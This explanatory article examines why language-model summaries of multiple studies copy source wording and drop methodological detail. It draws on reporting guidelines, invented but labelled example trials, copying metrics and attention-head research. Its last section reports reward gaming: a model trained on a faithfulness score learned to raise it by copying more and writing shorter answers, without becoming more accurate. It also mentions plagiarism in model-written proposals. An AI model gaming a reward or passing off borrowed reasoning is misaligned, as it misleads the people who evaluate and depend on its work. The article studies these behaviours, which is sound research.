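# Why LLM summaries of multiple studies tend to echo source sentences and omit methodological detail

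## What a summary of several studies should report, and how a language model writes one

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People now give them several research papers and ask what the papers show together. The answer arrives quickly and reads well, but it often follows the papers' own sentences closely and leaves out details of how the research was done, such as how many people took part, what the comparison group received, how long the study lasted and how many dropped out. Much of the research on this problem comes from medicine, which has detailed conventions for reporting a study and for combining several.

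### What a single study reports

The standard way to test a treatment is a randomised trial. Researchers assign people by chance to either the treatment or a comparison, which may be a placebo (a dummy version of the treatment) or the usual care, and then measure both groups. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that the report of such a trial should contain. It is a reporting guideline, meaning a checklist of what a given kind of research report must state. Its purpose is to give readers the information they need for critical appraisal, which means judging how far a study's design and conduct justify trust in its result.

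A summary has no room for 30 items per study, but it can include the few that readers need to interpret the result. Medical researchers usually break the question into four parts, known as PICO: the patients, the intervention, the comparator and the outcome. The summary also needs the study's design, the number of people, and the outcome as the researchers measured it, because "pain" is too vague without a scale and a date. It should report the size of the effect and its uncertainty, as well as the study's limitations, which are the features that weaken its conclusion or narrow where it applies. Hopewell and colleagues ask authors to cover possible bias, imprecision and how far the result generalises.

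The table below describes three trials of one painkiller. The drug, the trials and all the numbers are invented.

| Invented trial | Participants | Design | Length | Difference in pain (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 adults | Blinded, against placebo | 12 weeks | -1.2 (-2.0 to -0.4) |
| B | 60 adults | Open label, against usual care; 30% dropped out | 4 weeks | -2.5 (-4.1 to -0.9) |
| C | 500 adults over 65 | Blinded, against placebo | 26 weeks | -0.1 (-0.5 to 0.3) |

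Patients score their pain from 0 to 10, and a negative difference means less pain on the drug. In a blinded trial, the people involved do not know who is getting which treatment, while in an open-label trial they do. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide to the checklist, describes such an interval as the range of effects compatible with the data, expected to contain the true value in 95 of 100 similar studies. Trial A is therefore compatible with a benefit of two points and also with one of less than half a point, which many patients might not notice. Trial C's interval includes zero and extends to at most half a point of benefit. Reporting that interval is more informative than writing "no significant effect", which could also describe a trial too small to detect anything.

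### Why the method belongs in the summary

Trial B reports the most favorable effects of the three trials, but it deserves the least weight, and a reader can see why only from its method.

Trial B was open label, meaning its patients knew they were taking the drug, and they scored their own pain. The CONSORT guide singles out pain as an outcome for which blinding is particularly important, since people who know they have had the new treatment may report more improvement. The evidence on how much this distorts results is weaker than textbooks tend to suggest. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies that compared trials with and without blinding. For yes-or-no outcomes, trials that did not blind patients gave somewhat more favourable results (a ratio of odds ratios of 0.85, where 1 would mean no difference), but the reviewers had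 low certainty in that figure. For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as pain scores, they found no clear difference between trials that blinded both patients and staff and those that did not. The lack of blinding is therefore a reason for caution about trial B's result, but there is no standard amount to subtract from it.

The drop-outs may matter more. Eighteen of the 60 people left before the end. If they left because the drug was not helping or made them ill, an analysis of only those who stayed will make the drug look better than it is. The usual safeguard is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

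Trial size also matters, and not only because small trials are imprecise. In *Small study effects in meta-analyses of osteoarthritis trials*, Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues (2010) compared large and small trials of treatments for hip and knee osteoarthritis, using patient-reported pain from 153 trials. Trials with fewer than 100 people per group showed a benefit that was larger by 0.21 standard deviations on average. By the researchers' conversion, that is about half a point on a ten-point scale, or roughly half the benefit of a typical osteoarthritis treatment. The gap shrank to 0.12 after they adjusted for whether trials used intention-to-treat analysis, which suggests that exclusions after randomisation explain a good part of it. Adjusting for blinding made no difference. The researchers could not rule out that the benefit really is larger in small trials because they choose their patients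 more carefully or deliver the treatment better.

In *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 221 trials of COVID-19 treatments as in osteoarthritis. In 16 small trials of colchicine, an anti-inflammatory drug, the odds of death taken together were 22% lower with the drug. In four large trials, with more than 22,000 patients in total, there was no difference. A summary that reported "most trials favoured colchicine" without giving their sizes could be accurate about every trial and still mislead readers about the drug.

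### Reviews, syntheses and lists

Evidence synthesis means combining the findings of several studies to answer one question. A systematic review is an evidence synthesis that finds, selects and appraises studies by a stated, repeatable method. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces such reviews in health care, divides the work into ten steps in its training slides, *Synthesising and presenting results using other methods*. Reviewers define the question, decide which studies will qualify and plan their methods before they search. They analyse and present results at the eighth step, after collecting the data and assessing each study for risk of bias. Someone who uploads three papers to a chatbot has already done the searching and selecting, and a summary of those papers cannot make up for any relevant study that was missed.

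Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which pools the results statistically into one estimate. Where reviewers cannot pool results, or choose not to, they may write a narrative synthesis, which should still combine the studies, but in words. Ryan's guidance for a Cochrane review group encourages authors to investigate similarities and differences between studies, look for patterns, and consider whether design or delivery might explain them. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) add that authors should report the specific method they used and not just call the result a "narrative synthesis". Reporting guidelines for reviews, including PRISMA and SWiM, turn expectations like these into checklists.

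A list of study summaries, with one paragraph each on trials A, B and C, differs from a synthesis. Even if each paragraph is faultless, McKenzie and Brennan see two risks in the list. The writer may give some studies more prominence than others without justifying the choice, and readers left to interpret the research themselves may resort to counting results. Counting is tempting because it looks like synthesis. Two of the three invented trials show a significant benefit, so a count favours the drug two to one. But the count gives trial B's 60 people the same weight as trial C's 500, and it ignores the size of every effect. If two trials find the same effect and only the larger reaches statistical significance, a count of significant results can also record one success and one failure. McKenzie and Brennan call counting significant results unacceptable, and they note that authors often use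 vote counting without realising it, in phrases such as "most studies found".

### How a language model produces a summary

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pizard, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis*, explain the mechanism for researchers who write reviews. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

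P(wᵢ | w₁, w₂, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is the next token, and the terms after the bar are all the tokens before it. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. For a summary, the sequence starts with the user's instruction and the text of the papers, which together form the model's context. Each token of the summary depends on this context and on the summary so far. If the software gives the model only the abstracts, the context leaves out any detail that appears only in the methods section.

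Chat assistants generally sample each token from the model's probabilities, so two runs on the same papers can differ, and a drop-out rate missing from one summary may appear in the next. Always picking the most probable token would give the same summary on every run.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, which for Meta's Llama 3 was 15 trillion tokens. Instruction tuning then uses a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses, from which the model learns what people expect when they ask for a summary. Preference training adjusts it further towards answers that people prefer. These later stages largely determine the tone, length and structure of the model's answers. Many recent models are also trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They can use it to compare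 studies before reaching a conclusion, but the training doesn't guarantee that they will. A Cochrane reviewer has to assess risk of bias before starting the analysis, whereas a model does so only if its training or the user's instructions lead it to.

Researchers call a summary extractive if it is built from the source's own words and abstractive if it is written in new words. The difference is a matter of degree. An LLM generates all its text one token at a time, but it can still reproduce a source sentence exactly.

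### A poor summary and a good one

Suppose that the abstracts of the three invented trials end with these conclusions. Trial A: "The drug produced a significant reduction in pain compared with placebo." Trial B: "Patients taking the drug reported substantial improvement in their pain." Trial C: "The drug did not significantly reduce pain in older adults." A poor summary, also invented, might run:

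> One trial found that the drug produced a significant reduction in pain compared with placebo. In a second trial, patients taking the drug reported substantial improvement in their pain. A third trial found that the drug did not significantly reduce pain in older adults. Overall, the drug appears to be effective for pain, although it may be less effective in older people.

A good one takes more words:

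> Three trials with 800 participants in total gave conflicting results on whether the drug relieves pain. In a blinded trial of 240 adults, pain after 12 weeks was 1.2 points lower on a ten-point scale with the drug than with placebo (95% CI 0.4 to 2.0 lower). In a blinded trial of 500 people over 65, pain after 26 weeks was 0.1 points lower with the drug (0.5 lower to 0.3 higher), so a useful benefit is unlikely. An open-label trial found the largest effect, 2.5 points (0.9 to 4.1 lower), but it is weak evidence because it had only 60 participants, lasted four weeks and lost 30% of them. The drug may bring modest relief over three months. The trials do not show that relief lasts for six months or that people over 65 benefit. Because the trial in older people was also the longest, we cannot tell whether age or time explains its smaller effect.

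One of the poor summary's three faults is copying. It repeats all three conclusions word for word, and they make up 31 of its 62 words. Some details, such as confidence intervals, should be copied exactly. But a copied conclusion keeps its authors' emphasis, such as trial B's "substantial", and any vague terms they used. For example, the CONSORT guide cites a survey of 200 trials reported as "double blind", in which the phrase covered 18 different combinations of people kept unaware of the treatment.

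Another fault is that the summary omits sample sizes, effect sizes and length of follow-up. It also leaves out that trial B was open label and that almost a third of its participants dropped out.

The last failure is that the summary doesn't combine the studies. Its closing sentence looks like a synthesis, but it rests on a two-to-one count of the trials and a guess about age. The good summary reaches a different answer because its writer weighed the trials by their methods and considered why they disagree.

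A model can do one of these things well and another badly. When Pizard and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of research papers, they judged the summaries of individual papers very good. They then asked the same models to sort the limitations reported in those papers into set categories. The categories the models assigned were mostly right, but the models missed so many that their overall agreement with a researcher's analysis was barely better than chance. This was one team's test against one person's analysis, and newer models have since replaced the two tested.

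Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place or make them worse. The sentence "People on the medicine hurt less in two studies out of three" copies no phrase from the invented abstracts, but it omits as much as the poor summary does. Taking a sentence from each methods section would supply the missing details and add more copied text. The table of the three trials gives every number without combining the results. A single average for all 800 participants would combine them but omit the fact that 18 people left trial B.

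## How closely summaries follow the wording of their sources

The poor summary of the three painkiller trials took half its words from the trials' own conclusions. A reader can count the copied words in one summary by hand, but researchers need a measure that a program can compute to compare thousands of summaries, or models with people. The usual measures come from research on news summaries.

### Measures of copying

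To describe how the summaries of 38 news publishers differed in style, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, defined two measures called coverage and density. Both start from the fragments that a summary shares with its source. A program reads the summary from its first word and looks for the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the source. It marks that run as a fragment, moves on to the word after it and repeats the search. A word that occurs nowhere in the source belongs to no fragment. Then:

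Coverage = Σ|f| / |S|

Density = Σ|f|² / |S|

Here |f| is the number of words in a fragment, |S| is the number of words in the summary, and Σ means the sum over all fragments. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in shared fragments. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, counting words outside any fragment as zero. In Grusky and colleagues' example, a ten-word summary with fragments of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of 2.5. If the same seven words were all one-word fragments, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would fall to 0.7.

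Another common measure is the share of novel n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words in the summary that do not occur in the source. A higher share means less copying.

The table shows three ways of reporting the invented source sentence "The drug reduced pain scores by 1.2 points compared with placebo at 12 weeks."

| Summary sentence | Coverage | Density | Novel single words | Novel three-word runs |
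|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced pain scores by 1.2 points compared with placebo | 1 | 11 | 0% | 0% |
| The medicine lowered pain ratings by 1.2 points relative to placebo at 12 weeks | 0.64 | 1.93 | 36% | 75% |
| Pain fell by 1.2 points more than with placebo in one trial | 0.5 | 1.17 | 50% | 90% |

The top sentence is a single fragment of 11 words, so its density is 11² / 11, or 11. The bottom sentence has 12 words and three fragments: "pain", "by 1.2 points" and "with placebo". The fragments total 6 words, so the coverage is 6/12. Their squared lengths total 14, so the density is 14/12. Of the bottom sentence's ten three-word runs, only "by 1.2 points" occurs in the source.

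Because a single shared word counts as a fragment, coverage and the share of novel single words give the same information, as the 0.5 and 50% in the bottom row show. Neither is strong evidence of copying, since any two texts about a drug trial will share "the", "patients" and "placebo". Density and the share of novel three-word runs are better evidence because long matches seldom happen by chance. Measured against the three trials' concluding sentences, the poor summary has a coverage of 0.63, about the same as the middle row of the table. Its density is 5.4, nearly three times that row's, because it copied the conclusions whole.

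### Summaries of single papers

*Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) is the most detailed recent comparison of summaries by models and people. In some review articles, the reviewer adds short notes to selected references, summing up the cited papers. Lyu and Ke collected 35,626 of these notes, mostly on papers in biology, chemistry and medicine, and paired each with the abstract of the paper it describes. They used five pairs as examples in the prompt and the other 35,621 as the test. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, summarised each abstract, aiming for the length of the human note.

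| Writer | Mean length (words) | Novel single words | Novel two-word runs | Novel three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 33% | 74% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 35% | 77% | 90% |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 38% | 81% | 93% |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 39% | 81% | 93% |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 40% | 82% | 93% |
| Researchers | 25 | 46% | 86% | 95% |

All five models stayed closer to the abstract's wording than the researchers did, on every measure. Of the three-word runs in the models' summaries, 7 to 12% came from the abstract, compared with 5% in the researchers' summaries, so the models reused roughly one and a half to two and a half times as many. In a 25-word summary, that means two or three borrowed runs instead of about one. Wholesale copying was still not the norm in this test.

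Length does not explain the result, though longer summaries have more room for borrowed phrases. Gemma 3's summaries were almost as short as the researchers' but still borrowed about twice as many three-word sequences.

In one of the published samples, the source abstract reports evidence that DNA damage induces "a senescence-like state in mature postmitotic neurons in vivo" (the neurons behave like aged cells that have stopped dividing). DeepSeek-R1 reproduced those nine words with one added comma. The researcher's note on the same paper kept "postmitotic" and "in vivo" but used them in a new, shorter sentence.

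Lyu and Ke also examined which parts of the abstract the summary's words came from. A classifier based on DeepSeek-R1 labelled each sentence of the abstract as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. They then divided each summary word among those parts according to how often it occurred in each, adjusted for the part's length. For example, a word that occurs once in 50 words of methods and twice in 40 words of results counts as 29% methods and 71% results. Models and researchers both drew most on the results and least on the objective. Both also followed the usual order from background to conclusions, and DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss matched the abstract's order most closely. New words tended to appear at the start of a summary and to be framing words such as "study" and "demonstrates", so some of the measured novelty comes from standard openings rather than from rewording the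 findings.

The comparison has several weak points:

- Each summary covered one abstract, usually in one or two sentences. A summary of three full papers is a different task.
- The researchers may have read the whole paper, while the models had only the abstract. One researcher's note on a bacterial genome mentions 163 pairs of related genes, a figure that the abstract does not contain. The measure records such facts as original wording.
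- Lyu and Ke switched off intermediate reasoning in DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Qwen3.
- Some outputs were nonsense. Given an abstract on sea urchin genes, Qwen3 wrote about tropical cyclones. Nonsense of this kind scores as highly novel, so the averages for the less stable models may flatter them.

Earlier LLMs also tended to reuse source wording. In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and an early ChatGPT the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews, without their conclusions, and asked for four-sentence summaries. Both models' summaries copied far more from the abstracts than the review authors' own conclusions did. But an author's conclusion also interprets the evidence and draws on the full review, so it would contain more new wording anyway. Tang and colleagues noted that summarising all the studies within a review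 would have been a more realistic task, but the text would not have fitted into the models' input at the time.

Two papers report coverage and density. Lin, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-Prompt-Refine*, used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to write abstracts for biomedical articles from their full text. Their program sorted each article's paragraphs into background, objectives, methods, results, conclusions and other material, then had the model summarise each group and merge the summaries. Wang, Lin and Kao (2026), in *SCURank*, compared news summaries by nine LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with human-written ones. They also trained much smaller models to imitate the LLMs' summaries.

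| Test | Writer | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, biomedical articles | The articles' authors | 0.74 | 6.65 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B, in stages | 0.89 | 4.69 |
| Wang and colleagues, news articles | People | 0.81 | 2.07 |
| | Nine LLMs, average | 0.83 | 2.70 |
| | Small models trained on LLM summaries | 0.93 to 0.98 | 6.0 to 18.5 |

When summarising news, the LLMs followed the source's wording about as closely as people did, but the small imitator models copied at length. A result for a small summarising model is therefore weak evidence of how much a chat assistant copies.

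In the biomedical study, the model took more of its words from the article than the authors did in their abstract, but in shorter runs. Authors evidently carry whole phrases from their paper into its abstract. Whether a model is more extractive than a human therefore depends on which human it is compared with, because a reviewer describing someone else's work in a sentence copies less than an author condensing their own.

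The scores from the two tests are not directly comparable with each other or with Lyu and Ke's. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) point out in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* that the share of novel n-grams ignores the source's length. A 20-word summary with 50% novel words gets the same score whether its source has 100 words or 10,000, although the longer source offers far more chances to match. Each added paper makes the problem worse, because it can raise the coverage of an unchanged summary but never lower it.

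### Summaries of several papers

Few papers directly measure how closely LLM summaries of multiple studies follow the wording of their sources. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) and *SurveyGen* (2025) both test models on writing surveys of a scientific field from many papers, but they compute word overlap with a human-written survey on the same topic. A high score means that the model's survey resembled a human expert's, and doesn't show how much text came from the underlying papers. An earlier test on 50 Cochrane reviews, *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), had raters judge whether the model's synthesis was supported by its inputs and agreed with the reviewers' conclusions, but not whether it copied their wording.

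Coverage and density can be calculated against several sources at once. *Multi-News* (2019) applied them to human summaries of multiple news articles and found these about as extractive as the summaries in a standard single-article collection. Anyone with a set of model-written syntheses and their source papers could run the same calculation.

The nearest evidence on research papers comes from a plagiarism-detection contest, described in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The organisers had language models merge two to four papers into a new one, and asked contestants to find the originals among 100,000 articles. The main collection of merged papers is weak evidence about copying, because the prompt forbade large verbatim chunks and the organisers then selected papers that still bore traces of their sources. A side collection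 is more useful because the organisers did not select for traces, and gpt-oss-120b received three full papers in a single prompt with no instruction about copying.

They then tried BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Using each merged paper as the query, BM25 placed 55% of the true sources in its top ten, out of 100,000 candidates. The best contest entry tested on that collection reached 80%. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think this works mainly because specialised terms often survive even heavy paraphrase. The result shows that a merged text usually keeps enough of its sources' vocabulary to identify them, but not how many sentences the model copied. Technical terms that any competent writer would have kept could be enough to make a paper traceable.

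*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five datasets, one of which supplies several documents per summary. On all five, the models followed the source's order more closely than people did and used a less varied vocabulary. None of the seven linguistic measures counts shared wording, so the study does not show whether these newer models copy less than the ones Lyu and Ke tested. But order matters for a synthesis. If a user pastes in trials A, B and C, a summary that keeps to that order will cover them one after another, as a list does.

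### Quotation, copying and proper reuse

A high overlap score does not necessarily mean that a summary is faulty. If a summary quotes trial B's authors as calling the improvement "substantial", readers can tell whose judgement it is and discount it. If it repeats the authors' sentence without quotation marks, readers will take "substantial" for the summariser's own assessment. A citation at the end does not fully fix this, because it shows where the finding came from but not who chose the adjective. Coverage and density would be much the same with or without the quotation marks, because both measures match words, not punctuation.

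Software for checking papers can classify similar wording more carefully. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares a submitted paper with earlier ones, looks for closely similar passages of at least 30 words. It labels a passage "direct" if it is verbatim and lacks quotation marks or a citation, and "paraphrase" if it rewords the original without attribution. The 30-word threshold suits whole papers, but it would miss all the copying in the poor summary of the painkiller trials, where the longest copied run is 11 words.

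A summary ought to reuse technical terms and numbers from its sources. Replacing "intention-to-treat analysis" with a synonym, for example, would only make it harder to recognise. Greiner-Petter and colleagues read some of the merged papers and noticed that the models rarely changed numbers when paraphrasing. Matching numbers alone still found only 9% of the sources in the side collection, perhaps because the merged papers left out most of the numbers or because many papers contain the same ones.

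Stock phrases also inflate the scores. *Project Alexandria* (2025) had language models restate the content of scientific abstracts in a structured form, to keep the facts and drop the protected wording. Overlap in five-word runs was below 3% for one of its two best models, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers inspected the longest surviving runs and found that most were filler phrases common in scientific writing. The low figure also shows that a model can avoid nearly all close copying when its task is to restate the content.

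Some copying may go along with greater accuracy. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) examined six models' answers to 839 questions, each supplied with a source text. The models that copied more, as measured by coverage and density, made fewer statements that the text did not support. This is only a correlation across six models, and the better models may simply have been both more accurate and more literal. Still, anyone trying to lower a summary's overlap score should check that its errors do not increase.

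### What word overlap misses

The middle sentence in the table of examples, "The medicine lowered pain ratings…", is the source sentence with five words replaced by synonyms. It makes the same points in the same order and with the same grammar. Yet its density is 1.93, compared with 14 for a full copy, and three-quarters of its three-word runs count as novel. A model that does this throughout would look original by the figures in Lyu and Ke's test.

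Near-copies of this sort can be several times as common as exact ones, so counting only exact matches can miss most of the close resemblance. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) examined "key facts", short statements that a language model had drawn from source documents. On average, 3.9% of them matched a source sentence exactly. For news, 4.7% matched exactly, while 16.3% were at least 90% similar to a source sentence in a character-by-character comparison. However, key facts are not summaries, and single facts leave little room for rewording.

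A summary can take ideas and arguments from a source while sharing hardly any of its words. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) reports considerable plagiarism in LLM-generated research proposals, sophisticated enough that reviewers would need much more time to find it. Borrowing ideas was itself the offence in those proposals, whereas a summary is supposed to take its ideas from its sources. The problem in a summary is repeating a source's reasoning without saying where it came from. Suppose trial B's investigators argued that their drop-outs did not matter because most people left for personal reasons. A summary could put that argument into entirely new words, present it as an assessment of the trial, and score as highly abstractive.

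Pooling the papers also hides which ones the copied words came from. If a program joins trials A, B and C into one long source, a summary that takes a third of its copied words from each trial has the same coverage as one that takes them all from trial B. Scoring the summary against each paper separately would distinguish the two.

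## Why models reuse source wording

Researchers have offered four explanations for why summaries stay close to their sources. The network contains components that copy text. Training can reward copied sentences because they are seldom wrong. Citations are easier to check when the wording matches. Instructions that forbid unsupported statements may make quoting the safe choice. All four could be true at once, but the evidence for them varies in strength. It is causal where researchers changed the suspected cause and saw copying change, correlational where they only saw the two vary together, and conjectural where the link rests on argument alone.

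### How a transformer copies

Most of today's LLMs are transformers, neural networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which let the network use information from earlier tokens while it processes the current one. A head gives each earlier token a weight, and the higher the weight, the more information from that token the head adds to the network's running calculation. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023 used in many of these experiments, has 1,024 heads.

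Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how two heads in different layers can continue a passage that has appeared before. Suppose the context includes trial B's conclusion, "Patients taking the drug reported substantial improvement in their pain", and the summary so far reads "patients taking the drug". Treating each word as one token, the process runs like this:

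1. As the model reads the paper, a head in an early layer passes information about each token to the token after it. The position of "reported" now holds a trace of "drug".
2. Once the summary reaches "drug", a head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for positions that hold a trace of "drug". It finds "reported".
3. The induction head raises the probability of "reported" as the next token.
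4. If the model writes "reported", the same search leads to "substantial", and so on through the sentence.

The rule works for any tokens, including random strings, so the model does not need to have seen the passage in training.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training. In the same short window, models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, but worse at predicting departures from a pattern. Given the opening of *Harry Potter*, models predicted the first "Mrs Potter" less accurately after this window than before it, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times until then. One-layer networks cannot chain two heads and never formed induction heads, but they did form them when the researchers altered the design so that a single head could do both jobs. Removing induction heads from small models took away much of the benefit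 of earlier text. The evidence for large models was only correlational.

Later work looked for heads that copy from long documents. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. One such sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. They credited a head with copying a token if the token it weighted most was in the hidden sentence and was also the token that the model wrote next. Each head's score was then:

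Retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and g is the set that the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and Wu and colleagues called these retrieval heads. When they switched off the top 50 or so, every model they tested failed the task more than half the time, while switching off random heads hurt performance much less. With a few retrieval heads off, a model might recall the sandwich from the hidden sentence but not the park, and with all of them off it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

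The same attention heads copied text before and after a model's chat training, so the ability to copy comes from pretraining, but later training may change how often the model copies.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the choice between copying and rewording, in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They found that models have two sets of copying heads, one that repeats text token by token and another that carries over the meaning of whole words. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and prompted it to repeat a sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence, changing "Comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and dropping the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama 3 8B, treated the same way, rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line. This is causal evidence that certain heads make a model reproduce exact wording.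 However, the paraphrasing result rests on example outputs, not a count, and the models were small and had no chat training.

### What the circuits do not explain

These experiments all used tasks in which the right answer is a copy, and none measured how much models copy when they summarize. A summary can use other words, and models also have mechanisms for producing them.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, searched for heads that retrieve by meaning. Such a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and make the model more likely to answer "Yuki", a person the text links to the tower. On such questions, disabling 50 of these heads in Qwen3-8B cut the overlap between its answers and the correct answers from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the 50 heads that scored highest on Wu and colleagues' measure left the overlap at 0.292. Studies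 that look only for literal copying will miss much of how a model uses its sources, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) also points out.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an attention head that works against copying by lowering the model's confidence in tokens it would otherwise repeat from earlier in the text. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the set of active retrieval heads changes as the model writes, so a fixed list of copying heads doesn't fully describe how the model copies.

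The explanation has another gap when the input contains several papers. All three invented conclusions contain "the drug", followed by "produced" in trial A, "reported" in trial B and "did not" in trial C. A head that matches only the last word finds three possible continuations, and the match doesn't favor any of them. Matching a longer run of words narrows the choice, but something else in the network must determine which paper to draw on and when to move to another.

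Mishra (2025) notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* that research on the inner workings of models has mostly overlooked summarisation. Mishra compared models before and after training on summaries and found that 62% of attention heads came to focus on fewer tokens. This suggests more selective reading, which could accompany either copying or rewording.

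Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its normal answers over those it gave with its retrieval heads switched off. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, its score for writing with citations rose from 3.1 to 5.3, and its score for summarising rose from 27.8 to 33.5. When they switched off other heads to produce the rejected answers, the summarising score rose slightly more, to 34.6, but the citation score barely moved. Strengthening the retrieval heads therefore seems to have helped citation in particular, with no special benefit for summarising. This is only indirect evidence about copying, because the scores measure quality rather than how much the summaries copied.

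There is strong evidence, at least in small models, that these circuits cause literal repetition, but it is still conjecture that they explain copying in summaries of several studies.

### Faithfulness and the risk of rewording

Even a model that can reword its source may copy it because rewording can introduce errors. For example, trial C found that the drug "did not significantly reduce pain in older adults". A natural paraphrase is "the drug has no effect on pain in older adults", but this is wrong because the trial's interval allows a small benefit. Copying the finding exactly avoids that error. Researchers call a summary faithful if its source supports everything in it, and *FEQA* (2020) reported that factual errors became more frequent as models' summary sentences became more abstractive.

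That was a correlation, but Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, varied the amount of copying through the training data. For one task, writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article, they sorted human-written headlines into four groups by coverage and trained a separate copy of BART, an older summarising model, on each group. Annotators then judged the headlines each version wrote for 200 articles.

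| Training headlines | Coverage of the model's headlines | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quarter | 50% | 72% |
| Second quarter | 61% | 80% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 87% |
| Most extractive quarter | 87% | 89% |

Training on more extractive headlines made the model copy more and make fewer unsupported statements. Copying may not explain the whole improvement, because headlines with many words from outside the source may also contain more claims from outside it. Training on the least extractive headlines could therefore have taught the model to add claims as well as to reword.

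Ladhak and colleagues concluded that a method claimed to reduce errors should be compared with a model that copies equally often. Two published methods made fewer errors than a standard BART model, but they also copied more, and they did not consistently outperform control models that copied equally often.

The trade-off is not fixed, however. For each article, the researchers chose the most faithful of the four models' headlines, and the least extractive if several were equally faithful. The chosen headlines had 64% coverage and were 98% faithful, compared with 76% and 83% for BART trained on all the data. This selection relied on human judgements of every headline, but an automatic selector also copied less and made fewer errors than the standard model, with 68% coverage and 86% of headlines judged faithful. The models could produce good paraphrases, but these were hard to pick out. The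 outputs were single sentences from a model that LLMs have long since surpassed, so the percentages should not be applied to a chat assistant.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, link copying heads to faithfulness in answers that the chat version of Llama-2-7B wrote from supplied text. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, faithful answers were closer in meaning than unfaithful ones to the tokens the head attended to. The heads with the strongest link between this closeness and faithfulness tended to be copying heads (correlations of 0.41 and 0.46). Disrupting the attention of those heads made faithful answers less probable, by more than disrupting other heads did, which is causal evidence that copying heads help this model produce faithful text. But the researchers traced most unsupported statements to a later stage, where the model lost information that the heads had already retrieved.

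### Rewards that favour copying

The strongest causal evidence comes from training that uses faithfulness as a target. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, examined a common score, the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model finds supported by the supplied passages. They broke it down like this:

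R = sₐ + ρ(s꜀ − sₐ)

R is the score, ρ is the share of sentences the model copied, s꜀ is the share of copied sentences that the passages support, and sₐ is the same share for sentences in the model's own words. If the passages support copied sentences more often than the model's own, raising ρ raises R.

In an existing set of answers, people judged 1.9% of copied sentences unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. At those rates, an answer written entirely in the model's own words would score 0.88 on average, a half-copied answer 0.93 and a fully copied one 0.98. A model can therefore raise its score by copying more, without becoming more accurate in its own words.

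Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximise the score while answering questions from supplied passages. They counted a word as copied only if it was part of a verbatim run of a set minimum length, which is a stricter measure than coverage.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied words | Mean length (words) | Questions declined | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
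| None | 87% | 39% | 74 | 6% | 46% |
| Reward for supported sentences | 99% | 73% | 14 | 0% | 28% |
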